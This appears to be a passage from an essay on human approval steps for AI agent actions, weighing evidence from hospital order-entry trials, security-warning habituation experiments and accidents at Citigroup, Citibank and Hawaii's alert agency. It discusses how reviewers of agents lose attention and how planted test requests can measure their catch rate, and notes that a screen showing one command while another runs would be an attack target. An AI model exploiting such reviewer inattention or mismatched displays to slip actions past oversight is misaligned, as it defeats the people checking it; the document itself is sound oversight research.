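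The method has a blind spot, which Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, acknowledge: it captures only errors that someone corrected before they reached the patient. Leaving aside false alarms,

events counted = wrong-patient orders × share that doctors notice and correct in time

An extra step could lower this count by preventing wrong orders, or by making doctors feel that they had already checked, so that they noticed fewer errors afterwards. Only the first would make patients safer, so a lower count doesn't by itself show that the step helped them.

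Wrong-patient orders are also only a small share of ordering errors. In the health system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour of placing them in 2018. They re-entered 11,537 of these for a different patient, but 112,114 for the same patient with a detail such as the dose or frequency changed. Confirming the patient's identity would not catch a wrong dose, just as confirming that a payment is for Harlow Supplies would not catch a wrong amount.

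### One click or three details

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff who could place orders. One group had no extra step. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen and had to click once to continue, while the third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age to unlock the screen.

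| Step | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
| Retyping | 40% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

Because these events are rare, a 40% reduction in the odds is about the same as a 40% reduction in the rate. Retyping added 6.6 seconds to each ordering session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), a report from a Bronx hospital that later introduced a similar step. The one-click check must have taken less time, since a doctor could dismiss it as fast as she could move the mouse.

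Retyping also did better than clicking. The published odds ratios give a rough comparison:

0.60 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.71, with a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.90

The odds of an event were about 29% lower with retyping than with a click. The interval is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for both steps sharing a control group. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions during ordinary hospital work, which makes it much stronger evidence for forced effort than the experiments with meal photographs and chatbots.

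Retyping probably works because the doctor types the details of the patient she has in mind. Suppose she is thinking of Mrs Adams but has opened Mr Brown's record. If she types Mrs Adams's initials, they won't match the record, and the order screen will stay locked. With the one-click version, she has to notice the wrong name herself.

A doctor can also defeat the step by copying the patient's initials from the screen. At the Bronx hospital, doctors had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth in a box that covered only about three-quarters of the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* notes that they could read both details from the patient's header behind the box. Retyping added 6.2 seconds per session at first, but only 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. The difference may be due to practice or to copying.

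Retract-and-reorder events in the Bronx emergency department averaged 4 a week during the eight-week pilot, down from 6.125 before it. That is 32 events where the earlier rate would have produced 49. The result is consistent with the larger trial but adds little to it, because a drop of that size could be chance and the hospital had no comparison group.

### A delay of two and a half seconds

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a delay in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, doctors saw a screen asking them to confirm the patient's identity and couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. The screen showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, according to The Hospitalist.

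Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% immediately after the screen was introduced (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch). The reduction remained when Green and colleagues used orders for hospital inpatients as a comparison. Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the screen, so most of the benefit seems to have lasted, although other changes in staff, software or training could have raised or lowered the rate in that time.

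Green and colleagues' study can't show how much the delay contributed, because no group saw the same screen without the delay. The nearest comparison is the one-click check in the trial by Adelman and colleagues, which reduced events by 16%, but that trial took place in different hospitals and its check displayed different details. Doctors in Green and colleagues' study kept the screen open for an average of 4.2 seconds, longer than required. They backed out of roughly 1 session in 200 because they had chosen the wrong patient, although some would presumably have noticed the mistake without the screen.

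Preventing each event took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 confirmations at 4.2 seconds a screen. Every event counted was an error the doctor would have corrected herself within 10 minutes, so the case for spending that time depends on whether the screens also prevent errors that nobody notices. The Bronx team argued that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so a step that prevents one should prevent the other. That is plausible for choosing the wrong name from a list. But the errors doctors soon spot on their own may also be easier to spot on a confirmation screen, in which case the screen would prevent a smaller share of the errors that reach patients.

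### Photographs, locks and questions

Some hospitals have reduced wrong-patient orders without adding a step to the ordering process. In a study of 2,558,746 orders, *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* found significantly fewer of these errors when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record had a photograph.

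That matches the effect of retyping, without taking any extra time. However, nobody assigned the photographs at random. A patient who arrives unconscious may be less likely to have one and more likely to be treated in a rush. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, clinicians and ordering situations, but such adjustments rarely account for every difference. The "CHANGED TODAY" label beside Harlow's account number is the payment screen's counterpart to the photograph. Because a label like that adds so little burden, it makes sense to include it whether or not the reviewer must also complete a step.

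A stricter rule, which let doctors open only one patient's record at a time, did not help. US safety guidance recommended this limit in 2016 because a doctor who switches between records after an interruption can end up ordering in the wrong one. *Effect of restriction of the number of concurrently open records* later reported a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians, half of whom could open one record and half up to four. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do electronic health records cause patient mixups* explains that the two groups had similar error rates.

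Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* why the guidance no longer includes the limit. The limit did not reduce errors, and it led some doctors to borrow a colleague's login or give orders verbally. They also warn that staff can bypass barcode checks by scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside. Reviewers could similarly bypass an agent's approval screen if they kept a second login for urgent payments.

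Asking doctors about something other than the patient's identity may also expose a wrong choice. A doctor who has to say why Mr Brown needs insulin may realise that he isn't diabetic. Lambert (2022) studied alerts about a drug's indication, the condition it is supposed to treat. With the alerts, cases in which a doctor abandoned an order and then placed it for a different patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. This is encouraging because the abandoned orders were never placed. But the rate at which doctors cancelled orders after placing them changed only slightly. It should have fallen noticeably if the alerts had mainly stopped wrong orders that would otherwise have gone through, so doctors might have corrected many of the abandoned orders before placing them even without the alerts.

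### When a block delayed treatment

All of these steps let the doctor continue after a few seconds. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested one that was much harder to get past. Their system stopped doctors from ordering both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. To override the block, the doctor had to certify, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

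The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the block or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desirable if the doctor did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Doctors responded this way to 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, about four times the rate in the other group (13.5% of 148 alerts).

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited for treatment they needed. Two had gone without the antibiotic and two without warfarin, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people".

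Part of the problem was how the trial defined success. Giving up on an order counted as the "desired response" whether the drug was dangerous or necessary. In agent approval, this would be like counting a wrong denial as a correct one. The researchers discovered the delays only because they also tracked what happened to patients.

The four cases matter because doctors rarely triggered the block. Those who faced it dropped 111 of 194 orders. At the other group's rate they would have dropped about 26, so the block led them to drop about 85 more, with one known delay for about every 21 of these. Some of those 85 changes must have prevented bleeding, but the trial doesn't show how many. Even at these hospitals, about 300 patients a year were receiving both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

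Delays can also do harm without a block. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported some benefit to prescribing. Besides Strom's trial, it highlights a study of an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after the hospital introduced the alert, so an alert can leave patients worse off even when it works as designed.

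This risk carries over to agents more directly than the benefits do, because the harm from waiting doesn't depend on who composed the action. Holding the Harlow payment for a day would annoy the supplier at most. But if an agent asks at 3 a.m. to restore a crashed hospital database, and the software requires a second approver who is asleep, the safeguard prolongs the outage. A blocking step therefore needs a way for people to bypass it in an emergency, and a record of how often they needed to. After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, which is a much weaker deterrent but lets them discuss the patient.

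Milder alerts can change a good share of orders if they appear only when something is probably wrong. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for a group of blood thinners. Prescribers changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34.2%). The team had chosen alerts for which there was a clear consensus on the right prescription, so doctors had reason to take them seriously. The figure doesn't measure how many patients benefited.

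### The second nurse

For riskier medicines, hospitals often require a second nurse to check the dose before the first one gives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the dose without being told what to expect. It is primed if the first nurse has already told the second something that could influence her, such as "this is five milligrams for bed twelve, can you sign?"

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) shows how rarely the independent kind happens. Observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these:

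| Type of check, where the rules required one | Doses |
|---|---|
| Independent | 36 (1.0%) |
| Primed | 3,296 (92.5%) |
| Incomplete or none | 231 (6.5%) |

An audit of the hospital's paperwork would have found excellent compliance, but these double-checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study concluded that primed checks conferred no benefit over a single nurse, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit, partly because so few doses went without a check. With only 36 independent checks, the study provides almost no evidence about whether those work.

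Where the rules left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and these had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses may have been good at choosing which doses needed a second look, they may have asked for help when the ward was quiet, or the more careful nurses may have asked more often. The intervals for voluntary and compulsory checks overlap so much that the difference between them could be chance, so these results don't establish that only voluntary checks work.

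Other research is no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so most of the literature can't be used to test independent checking, which ought to work best. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent review, lists reasons nurses skip or shorten the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also cautions that a documented check may not have been an independent one.

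*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested drug safety by placing deliberate errors in a simulation of giving opioids. Even in this test, participants typically performed only one of the seven items in the double-check, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record.

Double-checks at the children's hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, so adding a second approver takes far longer than retyping three details. A company that wants a second approver for payments should at least avoid priming that person. If the first reviewer writes "Harlow, 48,200, all fine, can you approve?", the colleague has an answer before she has looked at anything. To make the check independent, the software could hide the first reviewer's decision and the account number the agent proposed, and prompt the colleague to look up the account into which the company last paid Harlow.

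Even the first reviewer's check is influenced by the agent's proposed answer, which she has already seen. She is in the same position as the second nurse, except that the nurse can look at the drug itself.

### What the doctor knows

A doctor who opens the wrong record by mistake can catch the error when retyping because she already knows which record she wanted. The reviewer of invoice 4471 knows the payee but not the account number, so if she had to type the payee's name, it would match the fraudulent payment. The 40% reduction therefore doesn't predict the effect on agent approvals like this one, where a step that relies on the reviewer's memory might achieve much less.

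Nobody designs a wrong-patient order to look correct, though two patients may happen to have similar names. A thief who sends new bank details, however, is trying to make the payment look routine.

Doctors also tend to recognise their slips soon afterwards, which makes it possible to count them. A company could search its logs for payments that a reviewer approved, cancelled within minutes and approved again with a different account. It would learn something about hasty approvals, but the count wouldn't include the Harlow fraud, because the reviewer would have no reason to cancel until Harlow rang weeks later to ask for its money.

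The hospital results apply best when the reviewer has just told the agent what to do and already knows the target. If she asked an agent to delete the test database, having to type that database's name before the deletion runs would catch an agent that had selected the live database by mistake, as long as the approval screen didn't display a name for her to copy.

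## Does the effect survive repetition?

The first time a reviewer has to type a database's name before deleting it, she will probably read the name. After 50 harmless deletions, she may type it without paying attention. Apart from the hospital trials, most of the experiments on forced effort took place in a single sitting, so they can't show whether a step still works once it has become routine.

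Attention can fail over time for two reasons. One is habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that the brain forms a model of a message and automatically compares later messages with it. If they match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the message. A habituated reviewer doesn't look at Harlow's account number. The other reason is the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets even while actively searching for them. A reviewer subject to this effect does look at the account number, but after a year of correct ones she stops looking too soon or assumes that an odd one is fine.

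### When the wrong account is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to find tools among other objects in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

In some of these misses, people may have seen the target but pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the extra misses mostly disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that they had pressed "no" out of habit and noticed the mistake at once. Later experiments with harder targets still found many misses. A few seconds to cancel an approved payment might therefore help a reviewer who realises her mistake at once, but not one who never saw the problem.

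In further experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded that rarity changes how much evidence people demand before reporting a target, not how well they can distinguish targets from other objects. Demanding more evidence can be sensible. In standard decision theory, a reviewer should deny a request when

strength of evidence > (legitimate requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong denial ÷ cost of an unsafe approval)

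A warning sign's strength as evidence is how many times as common it is among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. If one request in 100 is harmful and both errors are equally bad, the sign has to be more than 99 times as common to justify a denial. If an unsafe approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong denial, any ratio above 1 is enough. A reviewer who hears complaints about late payments every week and has never seen a fraud may demand far more evidence than her employer would want.

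An inspection step can shorten the reviewer's search by showing her the changed account, but it doesn't affect how much evidence she requires before deciding. If the last 30 suppliers marked "CHANGED TODAY" really had switched banks, she may read the same label on the Harlow payment and approve it anyway.

### Dialogs that hold the button

*Your Attention Please* (2013), by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, reports the security experiments that most resemble compulsory inspection. The experiments tested "attractors", changes to a dialog that direct attention to the one field that matters. Some only changed the field's appearance, while others blocked the risky button for a while or until the user did something. The block began when the user moved the mouse over that button, and the user could always cancel.

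In the first experiment, 2,277 people recruited online thought they were reviewing games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed what looked like a Windows request to install a Microsoft browser plug-in. For some people the publisher was "Microsoft Corporation", and for others it was "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". Each person saw one dialog, in one of 12 designs. Seven of them did as follows:

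| Design | What it did | Installed the fake | Installed the genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 61% | 63% |
| High contrast | Showed the publisher in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Request | Asked the user to check the publisher and click OK | 55% | 68% |
| Highlight and delay | Moved a highlight from the button to the publisher, and locked the button for 5 seconds | 31% | 60% |
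| Reveal | Hid the publisher, then faded it back in over 4 seconds with the button locked | 30% | 56% |
| Swipe | Locked the button until the user moved the mouse across the publisher's name | 36% | 56% |
| Retype | Locked the button until the user typed the publisher's name, without pasting | 32% | 60% |

People who saw the control installed the fake almost as often as the genuine software. The designs that held back the button and directed people to the name roughly halved installations of the fake and only slightly reduced installations of the genuine software. The swipe design's improvement over the control was significant with the moving highlight but fell just short of significance without it.

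Swiping is most like opening a panel of arguments, since both make the user act on the relevant field without having to understand it. The request to check the publisher, which resembles a "Please review the details" prompt, had little effect. High contrast worked surprisingly well on people who had never seen it.

Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software, 23 later picked "Miicr0s0ft" from a list, so they had seen the name and installed it anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The other 8 couldn't identify the publisher, although they had typed its name a few minutes earlier.

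A second experiment, with 573 people, used a game that asked for permission to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. With the highlight and a 10-second delay, 19% granted access to all files and 24% granted the harmless cookie, compared with 51% and 57% for the control. The delay seems to have discouraged people from granting either request without helping them tell the two apart. Only retyping did significantly better than the control, and only in reducing the share of people who granted access to all their files but later couldn't say what they had granted (0 of 28, compared with 34 of 81 for the control).

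Studies of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else, also give little reason to think longer waits would help much. People who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared, and keeping it visible two or three times as long barely increased how many people noticed it.

### After the dialog becomes routine

In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues set out to wear down people's attention. They asked 872 people to answer as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first, only the "Yes" button worked, and a status field showed how many dialogs the person had answered. Halfway through, without warning, the "No" button started working and the status field changed to "Press the No option below to finish this study early." The researchers recorded who pressed "No" the first time that message appeared.

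| Design | Dialogs seen before the change (median) | Time spent on the last of them (median) | Pressed "No" at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 54 | 1.1 s | 14% |
| Control, shorter version | 22 | 1.1 s | 13% |
| High contrast | 50 | 1.0 s | 15% |
| Highlight and delay | 15 | 7.5 s | 59% |
| Highlight and reveal | 15 | 7.4 s | 56% |
| Highlight and swipe | 18 | 4.5 s | 43% |
| Swipe | 17 | 5.1 s | 58% |
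| Retype | 6 | 15.9 s | 73% |

High contrast, which had worked well on newcomers, was now no better than the control. According to the paper's abstract, the blocking designs made an informed decision two to three times as likely, but their percentages here are three to five times the control's. About six in ten people shown the control never pressed "No", even though the message kept appearing and eventually switched to capital letters.

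Retyping did best, but people had retyped only about six times when the message changed, because each dialog took so long. They were less habituated than the other groups, so the 73% can't be compared directly with the other figures. The shorter control is a fairer comparison for swiping and the delay, and it shows that people stopped reading an ordinary dialog within 22 repetitions.

Annoyance may have helped the blocking designs too. Someone tired of swiping had more reason to look for a way to avoid it, and the instructions had hinted that performing well might provide one. A reviewer tired of opening panels has the opposite incentive, because approving makes the prompt go away.

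### One follow-up and one replication

The third experiment couldn't show how far attention had fallen, because everyone had seen several dialogs before the test. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it with different amounts of exposure. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third as exposure increased. Some attractors also became less effective, but swiping and retyping, which made people interact with the field itself, did not.

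In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues ran the control and the swipe design again with the original software. They also reprinted the 2014 counts, so it is possible to compare the two:

| Dialogs seen before the change | Control, 2014 | Control, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

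In 2019, swiping still outperformed the control at every level of exposure, but it no longer resisted habituation. The drop from 55% to 37% is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 32, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 2014 result is also less certain than "no decline" suggests. The difference between 58% and 55% has an interval from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 11. A real fall of 10 or 15 points would fit both experiments reasonably well, and would mean that swiping slows habituation but doesn't stop it.

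That would make sense, because swiping is the same movement every time, and people can learn to do it while barely looking. Retyping an account number requires different keystrokes for each supplier, so it is harder to turn into a reflex. This is only a guess about why retyping might stay effective for longer, and Busse and colleagues didn't include retyping in their replication.

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by ignoring the message, so Busse and colleagues ran another version with money at stake. The 1,236 people who provided usable results had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, but lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from "Unknown".

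The chance to lose money lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Starting with 20 harmless messages rather than one raised that rate by 16 points, but by only about 1 point for people who had to swipe. This result is more favorable to swiping than the replication's.

However, the groups that saw more harmless messages at the start also saw fewer bad ones later. About half the later messages were signed "Unknown" in one group, but only about one in 20 in another. So the experiment can't show how much of the 16-point difference came from habituation and how much from bad messages being rare. The combined effect may be more useful to an accounts department than either effect alone, since its reviewers will see many payments and few frauds.

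### Changing the look of the prompt

If habituation depends on a message matching what the person remembers, changing its appearance should restore attention. Anderson, Vance and colleagues tested 12 variations of security warnings and found that four held attention best: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle, and a zoom as the warning appeared. They measured attention by tracking brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The brain's visual areas respond less to an image the person has already seen, but their response fell less when the warning kept changing.

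That work took place in a single laboratory session. It was one of 11 earlier studies that Vance and colleagues reviewed, none of which followed people over days or weeks. Only four measured habituation. The other seven inferred it, for example from people saying they had seen a warning before.

For *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues then scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined across the week. Warnings that changed in appearance lost less attention, and they kept this advantage for all five days. The researchers take the similar pattern across days as support for using short experiments to study habituation, although five days is a small part of a reviewer's working life.

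The team also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones or tablets and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. By the end, nearly 80% of those who saw changing warnings were still behaving safely, compared with 55% of those who saw static ones, according to Temple University's *Tuning out security warnings*. This experiment is much closer to real approvals than five minutes of clicking. It also shows that changing a warning's appearance can affect what people do as well as where they look.

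A changing prompt draws attention to itself, though, rather than to any particular field. A red, jiggling request to pay Harlow Supplies may get the reviewer to look at the screen, but she still has to know to check the account number. People also choose an option faster and more accurately as they get used to where it is, and they lose that gain when the layout changes. It seems wiser to vary the colour or symbol and leave Approve and Deny where they are.

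Habituation can also spread from one message to another. People who have seen a harmless notification many times pay less attention to a security warning they have never seen before, especially when the two look alike. If an agent uses the same grey box to ask permission to list files and to pay suppliers, its reviewers will learn to ignore both, so the payment prompt should look different from the start.

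### Planting tests among real requests

Airport security makes targets less rare with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener reports the item or clears the bag, she sees a message that she caught or missed an artificial threat. The tests give her feedback she would almost never get from real bombs, and they give her employer an estimate of her catch rate.

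A finance system could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting fake payments, as Anthropic once did with dangerous commands. If reviewers in an office caught 30 of 40 fake payments, their estimated catch rate would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 88%. That is precise enough to show whether the office performs more like Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, or much better, but not to rank individual reviewers or detect a small decline.

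Keeping reviewers alert would take many more tests. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 requests a month, one of them harmful. Ten tests would raise the share of bad requests from 0.1% to about 1.1%, but people in the luggage experiment still missed 30% of targets when targets appeared 1% of the time. Reaching 10% would take 110 tests, or about 43 minutes a month if each took the 23.4 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' participants typically needed to judge exact arguments.

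An office could spare the time, but reviewers would then see 110 test frauds for every real one. A reviewer who noticed Harlow's new account could reasonably assume it was another test, deny it, and forget about it. Nobody would call Harlow or find out who had changed the supplier's record. The software therefore has to tell reviewers that something was a test as soon as they have decided on it, so that they know to investigate when they deny something and no such message appears.

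An option that might take less work comes from Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments. Most of their attempts to make people less reluctant to report rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare. A company could begin each week with ten practice payments, half of them fraudulent, and tell reviewers they are practice. This has not been tested with payments. It would probably increase wrong denials too, because the practice led people to report targets on less evidence without making them better at spotting them.

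Open practice also avoids complaints that planted tests deceive staff. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tricked thousands of people with a fake installation dialog, and fewer than 2% objected when they learned the truth. But strangers had paid those people a dollar, and they had nothing more to lose. Employees who think a missed test will appear in their annual review may well object, and may start denying anything unusual to protect themselves. Telling staff that tests exist, without saying when, seems a fair minimum. The results would also be more trustworthy if the company used them to judge the approval screen rather than the person.

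Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. If every fake payment uses a round amount or arrives on a Monday, they will spot the fakes by that pattern while still missing real frauds, and the measured catch rate will be too high. The best source of realistic tests is probably the company's own past frauds and near misses, with the details changed. Tests also cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, so a reviewer who catches every changed bank account may still miss raw invoice rows hidden in an auditor's file.

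Planted tests also raise a technical objection, because an approval screen is supposed to show exactly what the software will execute and a planted test does not. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, which was acceptable in a disposable environment. In a live system, a feature that can display one command while another waits to run would be an attractive target for attackers. It would be safer to create a complete tool call that the surrounding program is built to discard, so that the screen still accurately displays a real record.

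### From twenty prompts to a working year

Retyping or swiping over the key field has held up better under repetition than making the field brighter. But the evidence for this comes from sessions of about five minutes, and someone supervising a coding agent may reach 20 exposures in a single morning. There is three weeks of evidence for changing the warning's appearance. Only the hospital studies ran longer. Wrong-patient orders were still about a quarter lower two years after the 2.5-second delay began, and the retyping trial lasted about six months. The 40% reduction in that trial is an average over the whole period, so the effect could have been large in the first weeks and smaller by the end. The two-year result is also a poor guide to how long an inspection step would keep working for a reviewer, because doctors know which patient they want, while a reviewer may never have seen the supplier's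 real account number.

A company could look for the decline in its own logs. In the third experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, the median time spent on the control dialog fell from 10.5 seconds on the first viewing to 6.1 on the second, and to about 1 second by the end. If the approval system records how long each reviewer keeps the bank details open, the company would see a similar fall within weeks. Some of the fall would come only from reviewers learning where to look, so the company would need planted payments to tell practice from inattention.

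## What do accidents show, and who carries the blame?

After a serious accident, investigators often reconstruct what was on the screen and what people clicked. Their reports describe how trained staff acted with real money or public safety at stake, which most experiments can't do. In the accidents at Citigroup, Citibank and Hawaii's emergency agency, someone accepted a prompt before the damage occurred, but an inspection step would have helped more in some of these cases than in others.

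### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software prepared a $444 billion sale.

The trader checked the size of the order. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, the order system had a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down that morning and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total.

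Two prompts followed. The first was a pop-up with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, and chose to override. The warning about the order's total value showed only that the total could not be found, because of the missing data. The second prompt, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

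The total had fallen because some of the system's limits were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, puts these at 65 of the 711 alerts. The order then went through several more automatic controls:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
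| Hard blocks cancelled | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected, for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended after selling began | $163 billion |
| The market bought before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls held back about 418 billion dollars, and the two prompts held back nothing. The firm lost 48 million dollars.

If the trader had been required to view every warning, they would have had to go through 40 screens, mostly about individual shares. The second prompt is more discouraging for advocates of inspection, because it showed the correct total in a short table and the trader still accepted it. The trader had just checked the size and seen the expected number, so they may have seen little reason to read it again.

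Typing the intended value in dollars might have worked better, since the software could have compared 58 million with 196 billion and kept the order locked. But a hard limit on the order's total value would have stopped it without depending on anyone's attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and it was set at 4 billion dollars by the time of the accident. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the accident.

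The trader found the mistake at 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, on a different system that showed the bank's overall position. The trader expected a gain in exposure of 1.075 billion dollars, but the system showed a short position of 800 million that was growing quickly. The trader recognized the mistake by comparing the order's actual effect with the expected one. A before-and-after view allows the same comparison before the order goes out, if the reviewer knows what figure to expect.

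### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank, which handled payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, was supposed to send the lenders about 7.8 million dollars in interest on 11 August 2020. According to the appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the easiest way to pay the interest, and perhaps the only one, was to tell the software that Revlon was repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal, about 894 million dollars, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. Unless they did so correctly, the software would send the principal out by wire.

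Three people had to approve the payment. One entered it, a second checked it, and a senior manager gave the final approval. The trial judge found that keeping the principal in the bank required changing three settings, and that all three people believed one was enough. The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without showing the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so answering "yes" looked correct.

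Requiring these three approvers to open the exact settings would probably not have helped, because they had already looked at the settings and misunderstood them. The third approval added little when all three shared the same false belief. Hospital double-checks have a similar weakness when the first nurse tells the second what to expect.

A display of the payment's effect would have had a much better chance:

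```
Received from Revlon for this payment     about $7.8 million
Leaving the bank if you approve           about $900 million
```

Anyone on the team could have seen that these numbers were wrong without knowing what the three settings did.

Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars. The trial judge let them keep it, but in September 2022 the appeal court overturned that judgment because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan wasn't yet due. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). An approval screen shouldn't present an action as reversible if undoing it takes more than two years and an appeal.

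### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill by telephoning the warning officers and pretending to be US Pacific Command. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but said "this is not a drill" in the middle. One officer later reported hearing only the middle part. At 8:07 that officer sent a real alert across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

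*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator. The officer who sent the alert chose it from a menu that mixed live and test messages. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes". The prompt was the same for tests and real alerts and didn't show the message again. Nobody else had to approve the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same alert systems.

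An inspection step would have shown the officer the text of the live missile alert, which the prompt left out. Whether this would have helped depends on what the officer believed. The text would have exposed the mistake if the officer had meant to send a test and picked the wrong line in the menu, but it would have looked right if the officer thought a missile was coming.

Investigators couldn't determine at first whether the officer believed the threat was real, because the officer refused to speak to them. In its final report, the regulator concluded that the officer did believe it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, showing the text again would not have helped.

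A second approver could have stopped this alert, because the other officers in the room had heard the word "exercise". Unlike Citibank's three approvers, they had information the sender lacked. The agency later required two officers to validate every alert and test. Calling Pacific Command first would also have worked, and the agency's director reached it at 8:10, three minutes after the alert. If a missile had been on its way, however, waiting for that call would have delayed the public warning.

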